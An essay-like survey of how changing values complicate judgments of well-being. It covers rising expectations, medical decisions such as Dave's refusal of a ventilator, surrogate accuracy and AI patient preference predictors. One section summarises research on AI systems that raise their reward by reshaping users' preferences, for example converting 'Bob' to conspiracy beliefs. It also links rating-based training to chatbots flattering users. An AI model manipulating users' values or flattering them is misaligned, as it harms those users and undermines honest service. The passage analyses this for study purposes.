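Some institutions have the opposite effect to the reminders. A good school gives people more to enjoy but also makes them harder to please. In *Happiness, Higher Wants, and Policy Evaluation* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026), Berggren models this using two older ideas. Arthur Schopenhauer's is that people raise their expectations when their circumstances improve, so the sense of improvement fades. The economist Frank Knight's is that welfare depends partly on learning to want better and more demanding things. People in the model can invest in broadening their outlook, which is good in itself but raises the standard by which they judge their lives. Their best path involves continued growth and rising expectations, and along it they may report less satisfaction even as their lives improve.

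Suppose, for example, that people's satisfaction equals how good their circumstances are minus how good they expect them to be. Before a school opens, a village's circumstances are at 6 and its expectations at 3, so satisfaction is 3. Twenty years later, circumstances are at 9 and expectations at 7, so satisfaction is 2. An official who looked only at the satisfaction survey would conclude that the school had done harm.

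Berggren's result assumes that personal development has positive value, so someone who thinks it worthless need not accept that the villagers are better off. The model also doesn't show how often satisfaction falls for this reason. A minister whose school reforms had made everyone miserable could use the theory to argue that misery can be a sign of growth. Berggren recommends that governments also measure meaning, personal growth and how expectations are changing, which would make the minister's argument easier to check. A pragmatic subjectivist would want to ask the villagers whether they value what they learned, even though it has made them more critical.

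### Rules for a system that can change its users

Computer scientists face a similar problem with systems that learn to satisfy people, since changing what people want may be easier than giving them what they already want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules that such a system could follow. The paper starts from a standard model in which a system repeatedly takes an action, observes the result and receives a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It then adds the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state affects how the person scores each action, and the system's actions can change it.

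In their main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob would rate the first showing at −100, but it would turn him into a believer, and he would then rate each further showing at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, two showings break even and three give −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show them, so no way of running the system is best by both sets of values.

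The eight rules differ mainly in which of the person's values they count.

| What the system tries to maximise | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|
| **Real-time reward:** each moment, judged by the person's values at that moment | The system gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| **Final reward:** everything, judged by the values the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
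| **Initial reward:** everything, judged by the values the person starts with | It can trap people in old values or make them miserable for the sake of them |
| **Natural shifts reward:** everything, judged by the values the person would have had without the system | People cannot gain from the system's improving their values, and harmful influence is still possible |
| **Constrained real-time reward:** real-time reward, but only if values develop just as they would have without the system | Often the system may do nothing at all |
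| **Myopic reward:** the next moment only | The system is less useful and can still exert harmful influence |
| **Privileged reward:** everything, judged by one set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the correct values |
| **ParetoUD:** an option no worse than inaction by any values the person could come to have, and that no other such option improves on | Often only inaction qualifies |

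A system that serves people's initial values can still have reason to influence them. In a version of Parfit's case of the poet, Derek wants to be a poet even though he would hate the life. The system would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would rate every step at −10. If Bob had started as a believer, the system would convert him again whenever he recovered.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of cases, a system that maximises real-time reward will always change people's values if it looks far enough ahead and the change raises their average ratings in the long run. But a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because people click on it now and only lose trust in the recommendations later.

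The last rule in the table, ParetoUD, gives a sensible result for the council's reminders. They leave the service unchanged, so they are no better than doing nothing by either set of values, and hiring helpers is better than sending them as long as residents with low expectations would also like longer visits. But the rule also rules out the reading group, which residents would initially have rated 4 instead of 5. An official who followed it would never expect anyone to give up a little now for something they have not yet learned to value.

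Carroll and colleagues point out that one can keep the numbers in Bob's case and change the story so that the influence seems desirable. The right rule may therefore depend on facts that the numbers leave out, as it does with the reading group and the sect. Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that each rule can fail but not how often. They suggest, however, that some failures are already happening. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles the rule based on final values and may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

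### Openness, consent and a way back

If scores can't distinguish a reading group from a sect, officials also have to consider how people's values change. One test is whether the influence would still work if it were explained openly. The council could explain what the reading group is for without spoiling it, but it could hardly tell residents that the helpers praise the service every morning so that they will stop wanting a better one. Openness is a good defence against influence that works only when people don't notice it. It helps less with the sect, which may be frank about wanting converts, or with Mary, who might well keep her Bronze plan after a letter explaining how defaults work.

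Requiring consent to the influence is more demanding, and it fits Haybron and Tiberius's argument from respect better. A man who joins a reading group because he hopes to start liking books has agreed to the change in his values as well as to the meetings. Carroll and colleagues note that their model cannot directly represent wishes like his about which values to have, and that adding them might help to capture autonomy.

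However, a child cannot consent to an education, and an adult may not understand what she is agreeing to if the experience will transform her. People also change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant is in much the same position as the Russian's wife.

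A third test is whether people can go back. *Misconceptions about nudges* defends nudges partly by arguing that people remain free to go their own way. That freedom protects Gretchen, who can walk past the salad to the food she used to eat. It helps people less once their values have changed, because they will not want to go back. Once Bob is a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories whenever someone checks what he wants. To be protected, he would also need to keep meeting people who think differently. Shogenji advises people who are uncertain about the future to keep their options open and their values malleable, so that they can adapt if their plans fail, but malleable values are also easier for other people to shape.

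The reminders fail the first two tests, and the reading group can pass all three. A sect that is open about its aims and lets people leave might pass them too, and an official who respects agent sovereignty would then have to let residents join it. Thomas's doctor can do better than Sunstein's example suggests. He can describe what Thomas might lose with and without the operation, say which he would choose, and give Thomas a few days to change his mind. Even then, Thomas's answer may depend on which description he heard last.

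## What account of a patient's good can guide treatment?

A doctor who tells Thomas which option he would choose in his place needs some idea of what would be good for Thomas. Medical ethics requires doctors to act for their patients' benefit, a requirement known as the principle of beneficence, but it has said much less about what counts as a benefit. Hall (2016), in *Making good choices*, sets two conditions for an account of well-being that could fill this gap:

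1. It must lead to a definite conclusion about the patient's good that a doctor can act on.
2. The doctor must be able to justify any recommendation based on it to the patient.

She argues that the standard philosophical theories have difficulty meeting both. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) describes a case that shows why. A 65-year-old woman who has been treated for acute leukaemia has decided against more chemotherapy if the disease returns. It returns several months before her first grandchild is due, and she is torn between having chemotherapy in the hope of seeing the child and refusing it as planned.

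### One relapse and three theories

A hedonist would estimate how the patient would feel each day with and without treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chemotherapy would give her 60 days at −4 and then a one-in-three chance of 150 days at 3, while refusing it would give her 60 days at 1. The expected total is −240 + 150 = −90 with treatment and 60 without it. This gives a definite answer if the doctor can make the forecasts, but the patient may not accept it as a reason to refuse treatment. She might want to meet her grandchild even if she would be too ill to enjoy the visit. A doctor who told her that an afternoon with a baby cannot make up for two months of nausea would be using a standard she doesn't share.

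A desire theorist can give the patient reasons she will recognise, because they come from her own desires. But she already knows that she wants both to avoid chemotherapy and to see the child, and she is asking which to give up. Railton's fully informed adviser could tell her, but nobody knows what an omniscient being would want, as the philosopher Hawkins (2021) points out in *Theory without Theories*. Many theorists assume that a reasonably informed person wants much the same things as a fully informed one. Hawkins doubts this, especially for seriously ill people. Most of us are bad at predicting how we will feel in unfamiliar situations, and all of a patient's options may be unfamiliar.

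An objective list theorist would say that a longer life, time with family and freedom from pain are all good for her. This leaves her problem unsolved, because list theorists seldom specify how much of one good is worth how much of another. Hawkins raises another objection, about patients who do not care about something on the list. If a person has no positive reaction to something and seems unlikely ever to have one, we usually take this as strong evidence that it isn't good for them. The list theorist asks the doctor to set this evidence aside but offers nothing equally strong in its place. Most people may benefit from more time with their families, but that does not show that a woman who has never cared about hers would benefit too.

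Pragmatic subjectivism was not designed to choose between treatments, but it fares much like the desire theory. A doctor who followed the woman's own values could easily justify himself to her, but he still would not know what to recommend, because the conflicting values are both hers and both concern how her own life goes.

### Three assumptions about patients

Hawkins found that none of nine current medical ethics textbooks discussed well-being. She thinks that teaching doctors the three theories would not help, but that without any guidance they tend to rely on assumptions that are no better.

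Some students say that there are no facts about what is good for people, a view she calls welfare nihilism. She doubts that they believe it, since they would not toss a coin to make an important decision about their own lives. Often they have only noticed that it is hard to know what is best for a patient, which does not mean that every option is equally good. Others are afraid of sounding paternalistic, but a doctor can discuss with a patient what would be good for them, and even try to change their mind, without taking the decision away.

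"Welfare medicalism" is the assumption that whatever treatment doctors normally give in a situation is good for the patient. This is often true, because the usual priorities of medicine reflect long experience and what most patients want. But a man with incurable lung cancer may be making himself miserable by trying to stop smoking. If the cigarettes are unlikely to shorten his life further, he may be better off smoking, and his doctor may be right to tell him so.

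Hawkins finds that medical ethicists most often assume a patient's good is whatever the patient wants, or whatever her enduring values dictate. The version based on enduring values allows for one kind of mistake, in which fear or a passing mood leads someone to act against what she cares about. But people sometimes get exactly what they have long valued and find themselves no better off. Hawkins calls this assumption "welfare subjectivism", which is narrower than what philosophers usually mean by subjectivism. A subjectivist who thinks a person's good depends on how she will respond to her life once she is living it could agree with everything Hawkins says here.

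She thinks Haybron and Tiberius come close to making the same assumption, though she allows that the gap between what people expect to be good and what turns out to be may matter less for large-scale policy. They could reply that they are describing what officials may promote rather than what is good for people. That reply is less useful to a doctor, because a patient who asks what would be best wants to know more than what she already values.

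### Mild objectivity

Hawkins proposes to start from three things that almost everyone agrees affect how well a life goes, whatever their theory. Two are good: happiness, and successful involvement with the people and projects one cares about, which she calls evaluative engagement. The third, suffering, is bad, partly because it prevents people from appreciating anything else. She then adds four assumptions about how to judge a choice, which together make up her "mild objectivity" framework:

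- **Mild objectivity:** some outcomes are better for a person than others, and she can be wrong about which. The facts that make them better can still be facts about her own psychology, so they may differ from one person to the next.
- **Epistemic humility:** it is often extremely hard for anyone to know what the outcomes will be, and therefore which choice is best.
- **Future-based truth-makers:** whether an option is good for her depends on how it affects her once it is part of her life, not on what she wants when she chooses.
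- **Death as deprivation:** death is bad for a person if living longer would have added more good than bad to her life. If it would have added more bad than good, death now does not really harm her.

The better of two treatments is then the one that leads to the future with more net value for the patient as she lives it. Hawkins wants doctors to notice when a patient is about to choose an option much worse than another available to her, but doesn't expect them to calculate net value precisely. For example, the patient may be giving up a great deal of happiness with no gain in engagement, or choosing a course likely to end in long suffering or death when another would spare her both and leave her with much that is good.

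She applies this to Dave, a fictional patient based on a 2013 news story. Dave was hunting from a tree when another hunter's shot startled him. He fell 16 feet and damaged his spine. Paramedics sedated him, and doctors found that he would probably be paralysed from the chest down. He needed a ventilator, and they did not know whether he would ever breathe without one. His family said that he had always valued an active life and would not want to live like this. When the doctors woke him and asked him, he said the same, so they turned off the ventilator. He died a few hours after learning his diagnosis.

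Many of Hawkins's students are content with this at first, because Dave acted on values he had held for years. She answers that many other people with spinal injuries thought as he did just after their accidents, but later came to value their lives. His love of activity shows what he valued, but not whether he could have been happy in a wheelchair. She concludes that he was very likely mistaken, though he might have been an exception. Someone should at least have waited until he was out of shock and told him how other people live with such injuries.

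Hawkins's other main case comes from the surgeon Atul Gawande's book *Complications* (2002). A man whom Gawande calls Lazaroff was dying of cancer, and a tumour was paralysing his legs. He chose an operation that might stop the paralysis, and died two weeks later in intensive care, in great pain. Gawande presents this as a mistake partly because Lazaroff had watched his wife die that way and had always wanted to avoid such a death. Hawkins thinks the choice would have been just as bad for a man who had no earlier views about intensive care and had sincerely come to believe in fighting cancer to the end.

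She supposes that the operation had a 10 per cent chance of sending him home without paralysis and a 90 per cent chance of killing him, either in surgery or in intensive care. Suppose also that his last months at home with paralysis would have been worth 4 to him, and that dying in intensive care would have been neutral, at 0. The operation would then be worth choosing only if 0.1 × *s* were greater than 4, where *s* is the value of going home able to walk. So *s* would have to be more than 40, which is more than ten times the value of going home paralysed. Since intensive care was in fact terrible for him, *s* would have to be higher still.

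### Who judges the life that Dave refused?

Hawkins's third assumption is close to Bykvist's rule that each possible self should judge only the life it leads, and it has some of the same difficulties. Dave might have objected, like the woman who would not move away from her sister, that he did not want to become a man who was used to such a life. On Hawkins's account, he would still be making a mistake if his later life would have been happy and engaged, while on Pettigrew's, whether he was making a mistake would depend on how much weight his present values have.

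Death also makes the comparison one-sided. Whether a woman moves to the city or stays, she can later approve of her choice. If Dave refuses the ventilator and dies, he can't later be glad that he refused, so only survivors can report how the decision turned out. Their reports are still the best evidence of what his life would have been like with the ventilator. They are weaker evidence that he had no good reason to refuse it, since the survivors' values may have changed in ways he would have rejected.

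The framework satisfies Hall's conditions in a case like Lazaroff's. It gives a clear recommendation, and a doctor can justify it to a patient by describing what will probably happen to him. It gives much less guidance for the woman with leukaemia. If treatment works, she may see the child, which would be the most important kind of engagement for her. If it fails, she may spend much of her remaining time in hospital. Unless the odds are very poor, neither choice is clearly much worse, and Hawkins would not expect her framework to decide between them.

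### How well do people predict life with an illness?

The case for questioning Dave's decision depends on evidence that people misjudge what illness and injury will be like. Hawkins cites four studies that found no relevant difference in well-being between people with spinal cord injuries and people without disabilities. Other studies she cites found only a slightly lower quality of life among injured people. Several suggest that differences in well-being among injured people have more to do with their social circumstances than with how severe the injury is. If so, Dave would need to know whether he could get a good wheelchair, help at home and a way to see his friends, as well as what paralysis is like in general.

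These studies can only include people who survived and agreed to take part. If the people most certain they could not bear paralysis refused treatment and died, the survivors may be more adaptable than Dave. The survivors could also be using a different scale from the healthy people, as the woman in Hall's example may have done after her illness.

Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) reduced the problem of scales by asking about mood at particular moments instead of life as a whole. They gave handheld computers to 49 healthy people and 49 otherwise similar patients on dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed and takes several hours at a time, usually three times a week. For a week, the computers prompted everyone at unpredictable times to record how they felt. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people, but the healthy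 people predicted that they would be much less happy on dialysis.

The healthy people also underestimated their own usual mood, while the patients were quite accurate about theirs. Part of the error may therefore come from a general tendency to think of life as worse than it feels. The study was small, so it could have missed a real difference between the groups. It also compared patients with healthy people and did not follow anyone from health into illness. Still, a patient who refuses dialysis because he expects to be miserable all day should be told about these findings, whereas one who refuses because it would end his career as a sailor need not be mistaken about his mood.

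People also misjudge risks in more general ways. *Understanding patients' decisions* (1993), a review of psychological research, found that people tend to treat things as either safe or dangerous, and so undervalue treatments that only reduce a risk. They also respond to how someone frames a problem, as Thomas did.

### Can a doctor know what is good for a patient?

Even if patients often misjudge their own good, doctors may be no better at judging it. The bioethicist Robert Veatch argues that medical training gives doctors no special insight into what is good for their patients, whichever theory of well-being is true. A surgeon may know how to restore movement in a hand without knowing how much that movement matters to the patient compared with three months off work. Veatch therefore thinks doctors should act as patients' assistants and help them achieve well-being as the patients judge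 it.

Groll, in *Medicine and Well-Being*, replies that doctors sometimes do know what is best for a patient, but not through their medical expertise. He describes Horace Johnson, a 40-year-old man with diabetes who has gangrene in one toe and may die unless a surgeon removes it. Mr Johnson refuses the surgery. A psychiatrist finds him eccentric but not mentally ill, and competent to decide. His doctor can be confident that, other things being equal, it is better to lose a toe than to die. But anyone else could be confident of that too, and the doctor's opinion on this point carries no medical authority.

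Groll agrees with Veatch that patients usually know more about their own ends, not least because a doctor may have first read the patient's chart only minutes before they meet. He concludes that doctor and patient should work out the patient's good together, with the patient taking the lead. Dave's case suggests that doctors can contribute more to this than common sense and facts about treatment. A doctor who has spent twenty years in a spinal unit has seen what happened to hundreds of people who thought their lives were over. Even without knowing what Dave values, she knows a good deal about what tends to happen to values like his after such an injury.

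Johan Bester (2020) looks for an account of well-being that combines the patient's view with an objective one. In one of his cases, a patient asks a doctor to amputate her arm because it is "filled with evil" and distresses her. He stipulates that she has no delusion and is able to decide, and argues that a subjective account would have to count the amputation as good for her. DeGrazia (2020), in *Value Theory, Beneficence, and Medical Decision-Making*, answers that the belief is plainly delusional and that psychiatric treatment would probably help her more than surgery. Losing the arm would also cause pain and disability that she would mind.

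DeGrazia gives a similar defence of subjective accounts in the case of smoking. He imagines Sarah, a 20-year-old who enjoys smoking and likes being contrarian, but who will dislike being short of breath in later life. If she would prefer to give up after taking this fully into account, smoking is bad for her by her own standards. If she would still prefer to smoke, a subjectivist has to say that smoking is not bad for her overall, even though it is bad for her health. DeGrazia assumes that few people, if any, would still prefer to smoke, but he offers no evidence.

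His answer about the arm may be too quick for patients in general. Hawkins discusses people with body integrity identity disorder, who feel strongly that a healthy limb is not theirs and desperately want a surgeon to remove it. She would judge whether amputation is good for them by asking whether anything short of surgery relieves their distress, and whether people who have the operation feel better afterwards or start to feel the same way about another limb. She would not assume that it is good for them because they want it, or bad because doctors don't normally remove healthy limbs.

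Bester himself proposes that doctors attend to freedom from pain, length of life, physical functioning and the patient's capacity for self-determination. DeGrazia objects that this isn't an account of what well-being is. These goods are useful to people whatever they want, and subjectivists and objectivists both accept them. This makes the list a poor theory of well-being, but doctors can easily justify recommendations based on it to patients. The list fails Hall's other condition when the goods conflict, as length of life and freedom from pain do for the woman with leukaemia.

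### What should doctor and patient talk about?

Emanuel and Emanuel compare four models of how doctors and patients might decide together, using the example of a 43-year-old woman whose breast cancer has not spread. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. Evidence at the time showed that removing only the tumour and then giving radiation led to the same survival as removing the breast, but the benefit of chemotherapy for a woman like her was uncertain.

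| Model | The patient's values | What the doctor does | Advice in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and the same as the doctor's | Decides what is best and encourages her to agree | Radiation and chemotherapy |
| Informative | Settled, and known to her | Gives her the facts and carries out her choice | None: he lists the options and the survival figures |
| Interpretive | Unclear or in conflict | Helps her work out what she values and which treatment fits it | Radiation, but not months of chemotherapy while she rebuilds her life |
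| Deliberative | Open to change through discussion | Also argues for the health-related values he thinks most worthwhile | Radiation, and a clinical trial of chemotherapy |

They would use the paternalistic model in emergencies and the interpretive model for patients with clear but conflicting values, such as the woman with leukaemia. Their general ideal is the deliberative model. They argue that people who act on their values without ever asking whether those values are good are not fully autonomous, and that a caring doctor can help them ask. They also consider the objections that doctors have no special knowledge of how much health matters compared with other things, and that a patient's treatment would depend on her doctor's outlook.

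Hawkins thinks none of the four models deals properly with the patient's good. The interpretive doctor counts treatment as a success if the patient realises her current values, whether or not she is better off. The deliberative doctor may argue for other values, but Hawkins objects that Emanuel and Emanuel never connect this to the patient's welfare. That is slightly unfair, since they do say the ideal doctor recommends what best promotes the patient's "overall well-being". But they don't say what this consists of, so the doctor cannot tell when arguing for health would serve it. A deliberative doctor might urge the man with incurable lung cancer to value not smoking, though it would do him no good.

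The deliberative doctor also offers reasons that have nothing to do with the patient's good. He recommends the trial partly because it will help women who develop breast cancer in the future. The patient may find this a good reason, but she should know that he is asking her to help other people. Otherwise, she may join because she thinks he has promised her a better treatment.

Brock and Wartman (1990) are more concerned with how patients go wrong. They list irrational choices that competent patients make, including choices that come from giving too much weight to the near future, thinking "it won't happen to me", or fearing pain or medical procedures. According to Hawkins, they recognise only mistakes in which patients fail to follow their own lasting values. Most of the list fits, but it also includes wants or values that "make no sense", which a patient could hold steadily. A doctor who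 relies on that category needs a way to tell a senseless value from one he merely does not share. Under Hawkins's framework, he could ask how living by the value will affect the patient.

### What may the doctor say?

Decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites meant to help patients choose without relying on a doctor's judgement of their good. They set out the options and the chances of each result, and often include questions about what matters to the patient. In 2024 Dawn Stacey and colleagues updated the Cochrane review of these aids, which covers 209 trials and more than 100,000 people. People who used an aid were about 1.75 times as likely as people who had usual care to make an informed choice that matched their values, in the 21 trials that measured this. The aids also improved people's knowledge of their options and gave them a more accurate idea of the risks.

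This is good evidence that, without an aid, many patients would choose against their own values or without understanding the options. But the trials measure a choice against the values a person reports around the time of choosing. If Dave had read a leaflet about spinal injuries, understood it and still asked to die because he valued an active life, his choice would have counted as a success. An aid can correct his beliefs about paralysis, but if he is wrong about what he could come to care about, someone has to talk to him.

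In that conversation, Dave's doctor can tell him that many people with his injury want to die at first and later value their lives, introduce him to some of them, and say that she thinks he would be making a mistake. She should also tell him that some people do not adapt, and that she cannot be sure he will. The leukaemia patient's doctor can tell her the odds of living until the birth and describe what the weeks of treatment would be like. He can ask what she feared most when she first decided against chemotherapy, and whether the baby changes that. If she wants to know what he would do, he can tell her and explain which of his reasons depend on medicine and which on his own idea of a good life. Neither doctor may exaggerate a risk, hide an option or wear the patient down by asking again every hour.

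If the patient listens to all this and is not persuaded, Brock and Wartman hold that the doctor must respect the choice, and Hawkins agrees. Groll accepts that living in one's own way is part of a good life, which may make a choice that looks bad for a patient good for him after all, but he denies that this is why a refusal has authority. Suppose Mr Johnson's doctor replied to his refusal, "I understand, and we will consider that when we decide what is good for you." Mr Johnson would be right to think that the doctor had misunderstood him, because he had made a decision that was his to make and the doctor treated it as more information about his good.

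If the patient's refusal counted only as one part of his well-being, the doctor would have to weigh it against the many years the patient might live if the toe were removed, and those years would often outweigh it. If the patient has a right to decide, the doctor should stop weighing once the patient has decided, or at least would need an exceptional reason to continue. Groll leaves open whether people have this right because having it is good for them. Haybron and Tiberius's principle of agent sovereignty gives the right another basis, which does not depend on patients choosing well.

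This right belongs to competent patients. Dave had just come out of sedation and learned that he was paralysed, so his doctors had some reason to doubt that he could make such a decision yet. They could have asked him to wait a week. But if he had clearly been competent and had still refused, keeping him on the ventilator would have been forced treatment, even if he was likely to thank them a year later. Hawkins insists that doctors who accept this should acknowledge that they may have to watch a patient do himself serious and permanent harm that they could have prevented.

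## Whose values decide for a patient who can no longer choose?

Dave might have recovered enough to decide for himself if his doctors had waited a week, but other patients never recover that far. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped. Paramedics revived her, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged her brain. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. Her husband and her parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted to live like this.

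People who decide for a patient like S usually apply three standards in order:

1. If she left an advance directive, which is a set of instructions she gave while she had capacity, they follow it.
2. If she did not, they use substituted judgement and decide as she would have decided.
3. If nobody can tell what she would have decided, they choose what is in her best interests.

In England and Wales, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors. Otherwise, anyone who decides for the patient must act in her best interests, and must consider her past and present wishes when working out what those interests are.

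Each standard involves an assumption about whether the patient's values last. Anyone who follows an advance directive assumes either that her values have not changed since she signed it, or that her old values still have authority if they have. This assumption is small if she has a stroke days after signing, but much larger if she signs at 50 and has dementia at 75.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgement into a question about what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had capacity, and a claim that others ought to decide the same way. S's husband can answer the question by imagining her as she was at 26, because she has formed no new values since then. The question is harder to answer for a man who has had dementia for ten years. His daughter could imagine him with the values he had before he fell ill, or with his present likes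 and dislikes but thinking more clearly, and he might decide differently in each case.

The best interests standard can be used even if the patient's values have not lasted. But whoever applies it needs a view of what is good for her, and theories of well-being disagree about that. A hedonist would say that keeping the tube makes no difference to S, because she feels nothing. An objectivist might think that being alive is good for her anyway.

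### How often do relatives guess right?

A surrogate is the person who would make medical decisions for a patient who no longer could. To test how well surrogates know what patients want, researchers study patients who can still answer. They describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, ask the patient which treatments he would want, and ask his surrogate to guess his answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed right 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not make the guesses more accurate.

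A stranger might predict a patient's wishes as well as a surrogate does. In one American survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so someone who answered "no" for all of them would have been right 75 per cent of the time. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) turned such findings into a simple rule in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that she will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the rule with surrogates, the rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 per cent. Surrogates did better here than in the earlier review probably because these scenarios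 were easier.

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a more recent review of studies relevant to dementia, found a median agreement of 71 per cent, with results ranging from 33 to 100 per cent. Two of the studies it covers suggest that talking does help. In one, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In the other, surrogates did better if they had listened to the patient talk about his values with a researcher. These studies had only 50 and 60 pairs, so they do not outweigh the earlier finding, but they are a reason to keep trying such conversations.

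Even careful relatives can guess wrong. A son may know that his father values independence but not whether the father would accept three weeks on a ventilator for an even chance of going home, and the father may not have known either until a researcher asked him.

### Do end-of-life preferences last?

A surrogate who correctly guesses the father's answer still knows only what he wanted on the day of the interview. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had asked people about end-of-life care more than once. Of these, 24 reported enough data to calculate how many preferences had stayed the same, and in 17 of the 24, more than 70 per cent had. Preferences were usually more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without a serious illness. Preferences to forgo treatment were also more stable than preferences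 to receive it, so on this evidence doctors have more reason to trust an old refusal than an old request.

A later review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), seems to contradict this. It examined 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

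Much of the disagreement may come from how the reviewers counted. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if she changed her mind even once during a study, and some of the newer studies questioned patients up to seven times. If each patient has a 10 per cent chance of changing her answer between one interview and the next, 10 per cent will have changed after two interviews. After seven interviews, which give six chances to change, about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶) will have done so, even though they are no more likely to change at each interview. In the better studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, each extra interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who had changed.

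Some of the changes look like people making or correcting ordinary mistakes. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. Other changes followed a hospital stay or accompanied depression or distress. Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than rely on preferences written down in advance. This is good advice for people who will still be able to talk, but it is less useful for S, whose family will have to decide without her however well they prepare.

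These studies don't show what happens to people's values in advanced dementia, because everyone in them could still answer questions about treatment. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) distinguishes predicting what a person prefers now for some future condition from predicting what the future person will prefer.

### Can a computer predict what a patient would choose?

If a crude rule can predict patients' wishes as well as relatives can, a better one might predict them more accurately. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public about hypothetical treatments and record details such as age, sex, education and religion. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), the survey would also cover general attitudes and relevant experiences. A statistical model would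 then use the answers of similar people to estimate how likely a patient is to want a treatment. It might estimate, for example, that 80 per cent of women like S would refuse a feeding tube.

S may be one of the other 20 per cent. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised predictor. Its developers would take a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it, and train it further on material by or about S. This could include her emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and shopping history, with more training on the medical records than on the shopping history. Doctors could then ask it what she would want, how sure she would be, and how much say she would give her husband. It might predict that she would keep the tube even though most women like her would not.

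In April 2026 the personalised predictor was still a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet finished or formally tested a detailed prototype. They were encouraged, however, by a test that two of their critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had helped to carry out. The test, reported in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another added information that a hospital would probably have, and a third used more about the person's own preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the highest average accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

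The models did better than the partners, but the comparison covered just one question with two possible answers. If 65 per cent of the participants had wanted resuscitation, a model that always predicted "yes" would have been right 65 per cent of the time. The models also used different methods from the language model that Earp and colleagues propose.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), tested a language model, GPT-4, on choices between two donor kidneys. Each kidney would work well for some years and poorly for others, and the patient would have to wait longer for one than for the other. GPT-4 predicted 75.5 per cent of choices correctly after seeing one other choice by the same patient, and 80 per cent after seeing five. But the 605 patients were artificial, and the researchers generated their choices from a statistical model of real patients'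 answers. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 can pick up a consistent pattern of preferences, but not that it can predict what a frightened patient in hospital would decide.

Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a prediction about a patient who can no longer choose by asking her, and that if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she says. Better tests would not remove this difficulty. Developers can only compare predictions with what people say while they are well, which is also how researchers test relatives' predictions.

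### Predictions and reasons

Some critics would object to a predictor even if it were always right. According to Earp and colleagues, the philosopher Stephen John thinks that decisions for a once-autonomous patient should rest only on the reasons, values and evidence she would have considered herself. S's insurance status might help predict that she would refuse the tube, but she would hardly give it as her reason. A personalised predictor does better by this standard because it draws on what she wrote about her own life. But Starke and Jox doubt that it could understand her reasoning as someone who has shared her life can. It might also fall back on the most common opinion in its original training data and express it in S's favourite phrases, which would make her family trust it too much.

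Earp and colleagues answer that it depends on what "understand" means. A language model probably has no experience of seeing how S's reasons fit together, but it may still be able to apply them to a new case.

Whether a system can account for a patient's reasons matters in practice, because those reasons determine when her preferences apply. Suppose a patient once told a friend that she would never want a feeding tube because her grandmother's had hurt. If she no longer feels pain, her husband could see that this is no reason to remove her tube. A system that simply treated her remark as a refusal would predict the wrong choice, an error it might avoid by taking her reason into account.

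Better technology cannot answer another part of the objection. A directive S signs is her own decision, but a prediction is only evidence of what she would have decided. As Groll argued about Mr Johnson and his toe, a person's decision has an authority that evidence about her good does not. It would therefore be wrong to set aside a clear directive because a computer predicted that she would have changed her mind. But if S never decided anything, her husband is also relying on evidence, so respect for her gives him no reason to ignore a good prediction.

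A surrogate may still have a claim to make the decision, particularly if the patient would have wanted him to. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had decided for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a tool that predicts what the patient would have chosen, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they would not use one because they had gone by the patient's best interests, not by what the patient would have chosen, which is the standard the predictor is meant to help surrogates meet.

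### Margo

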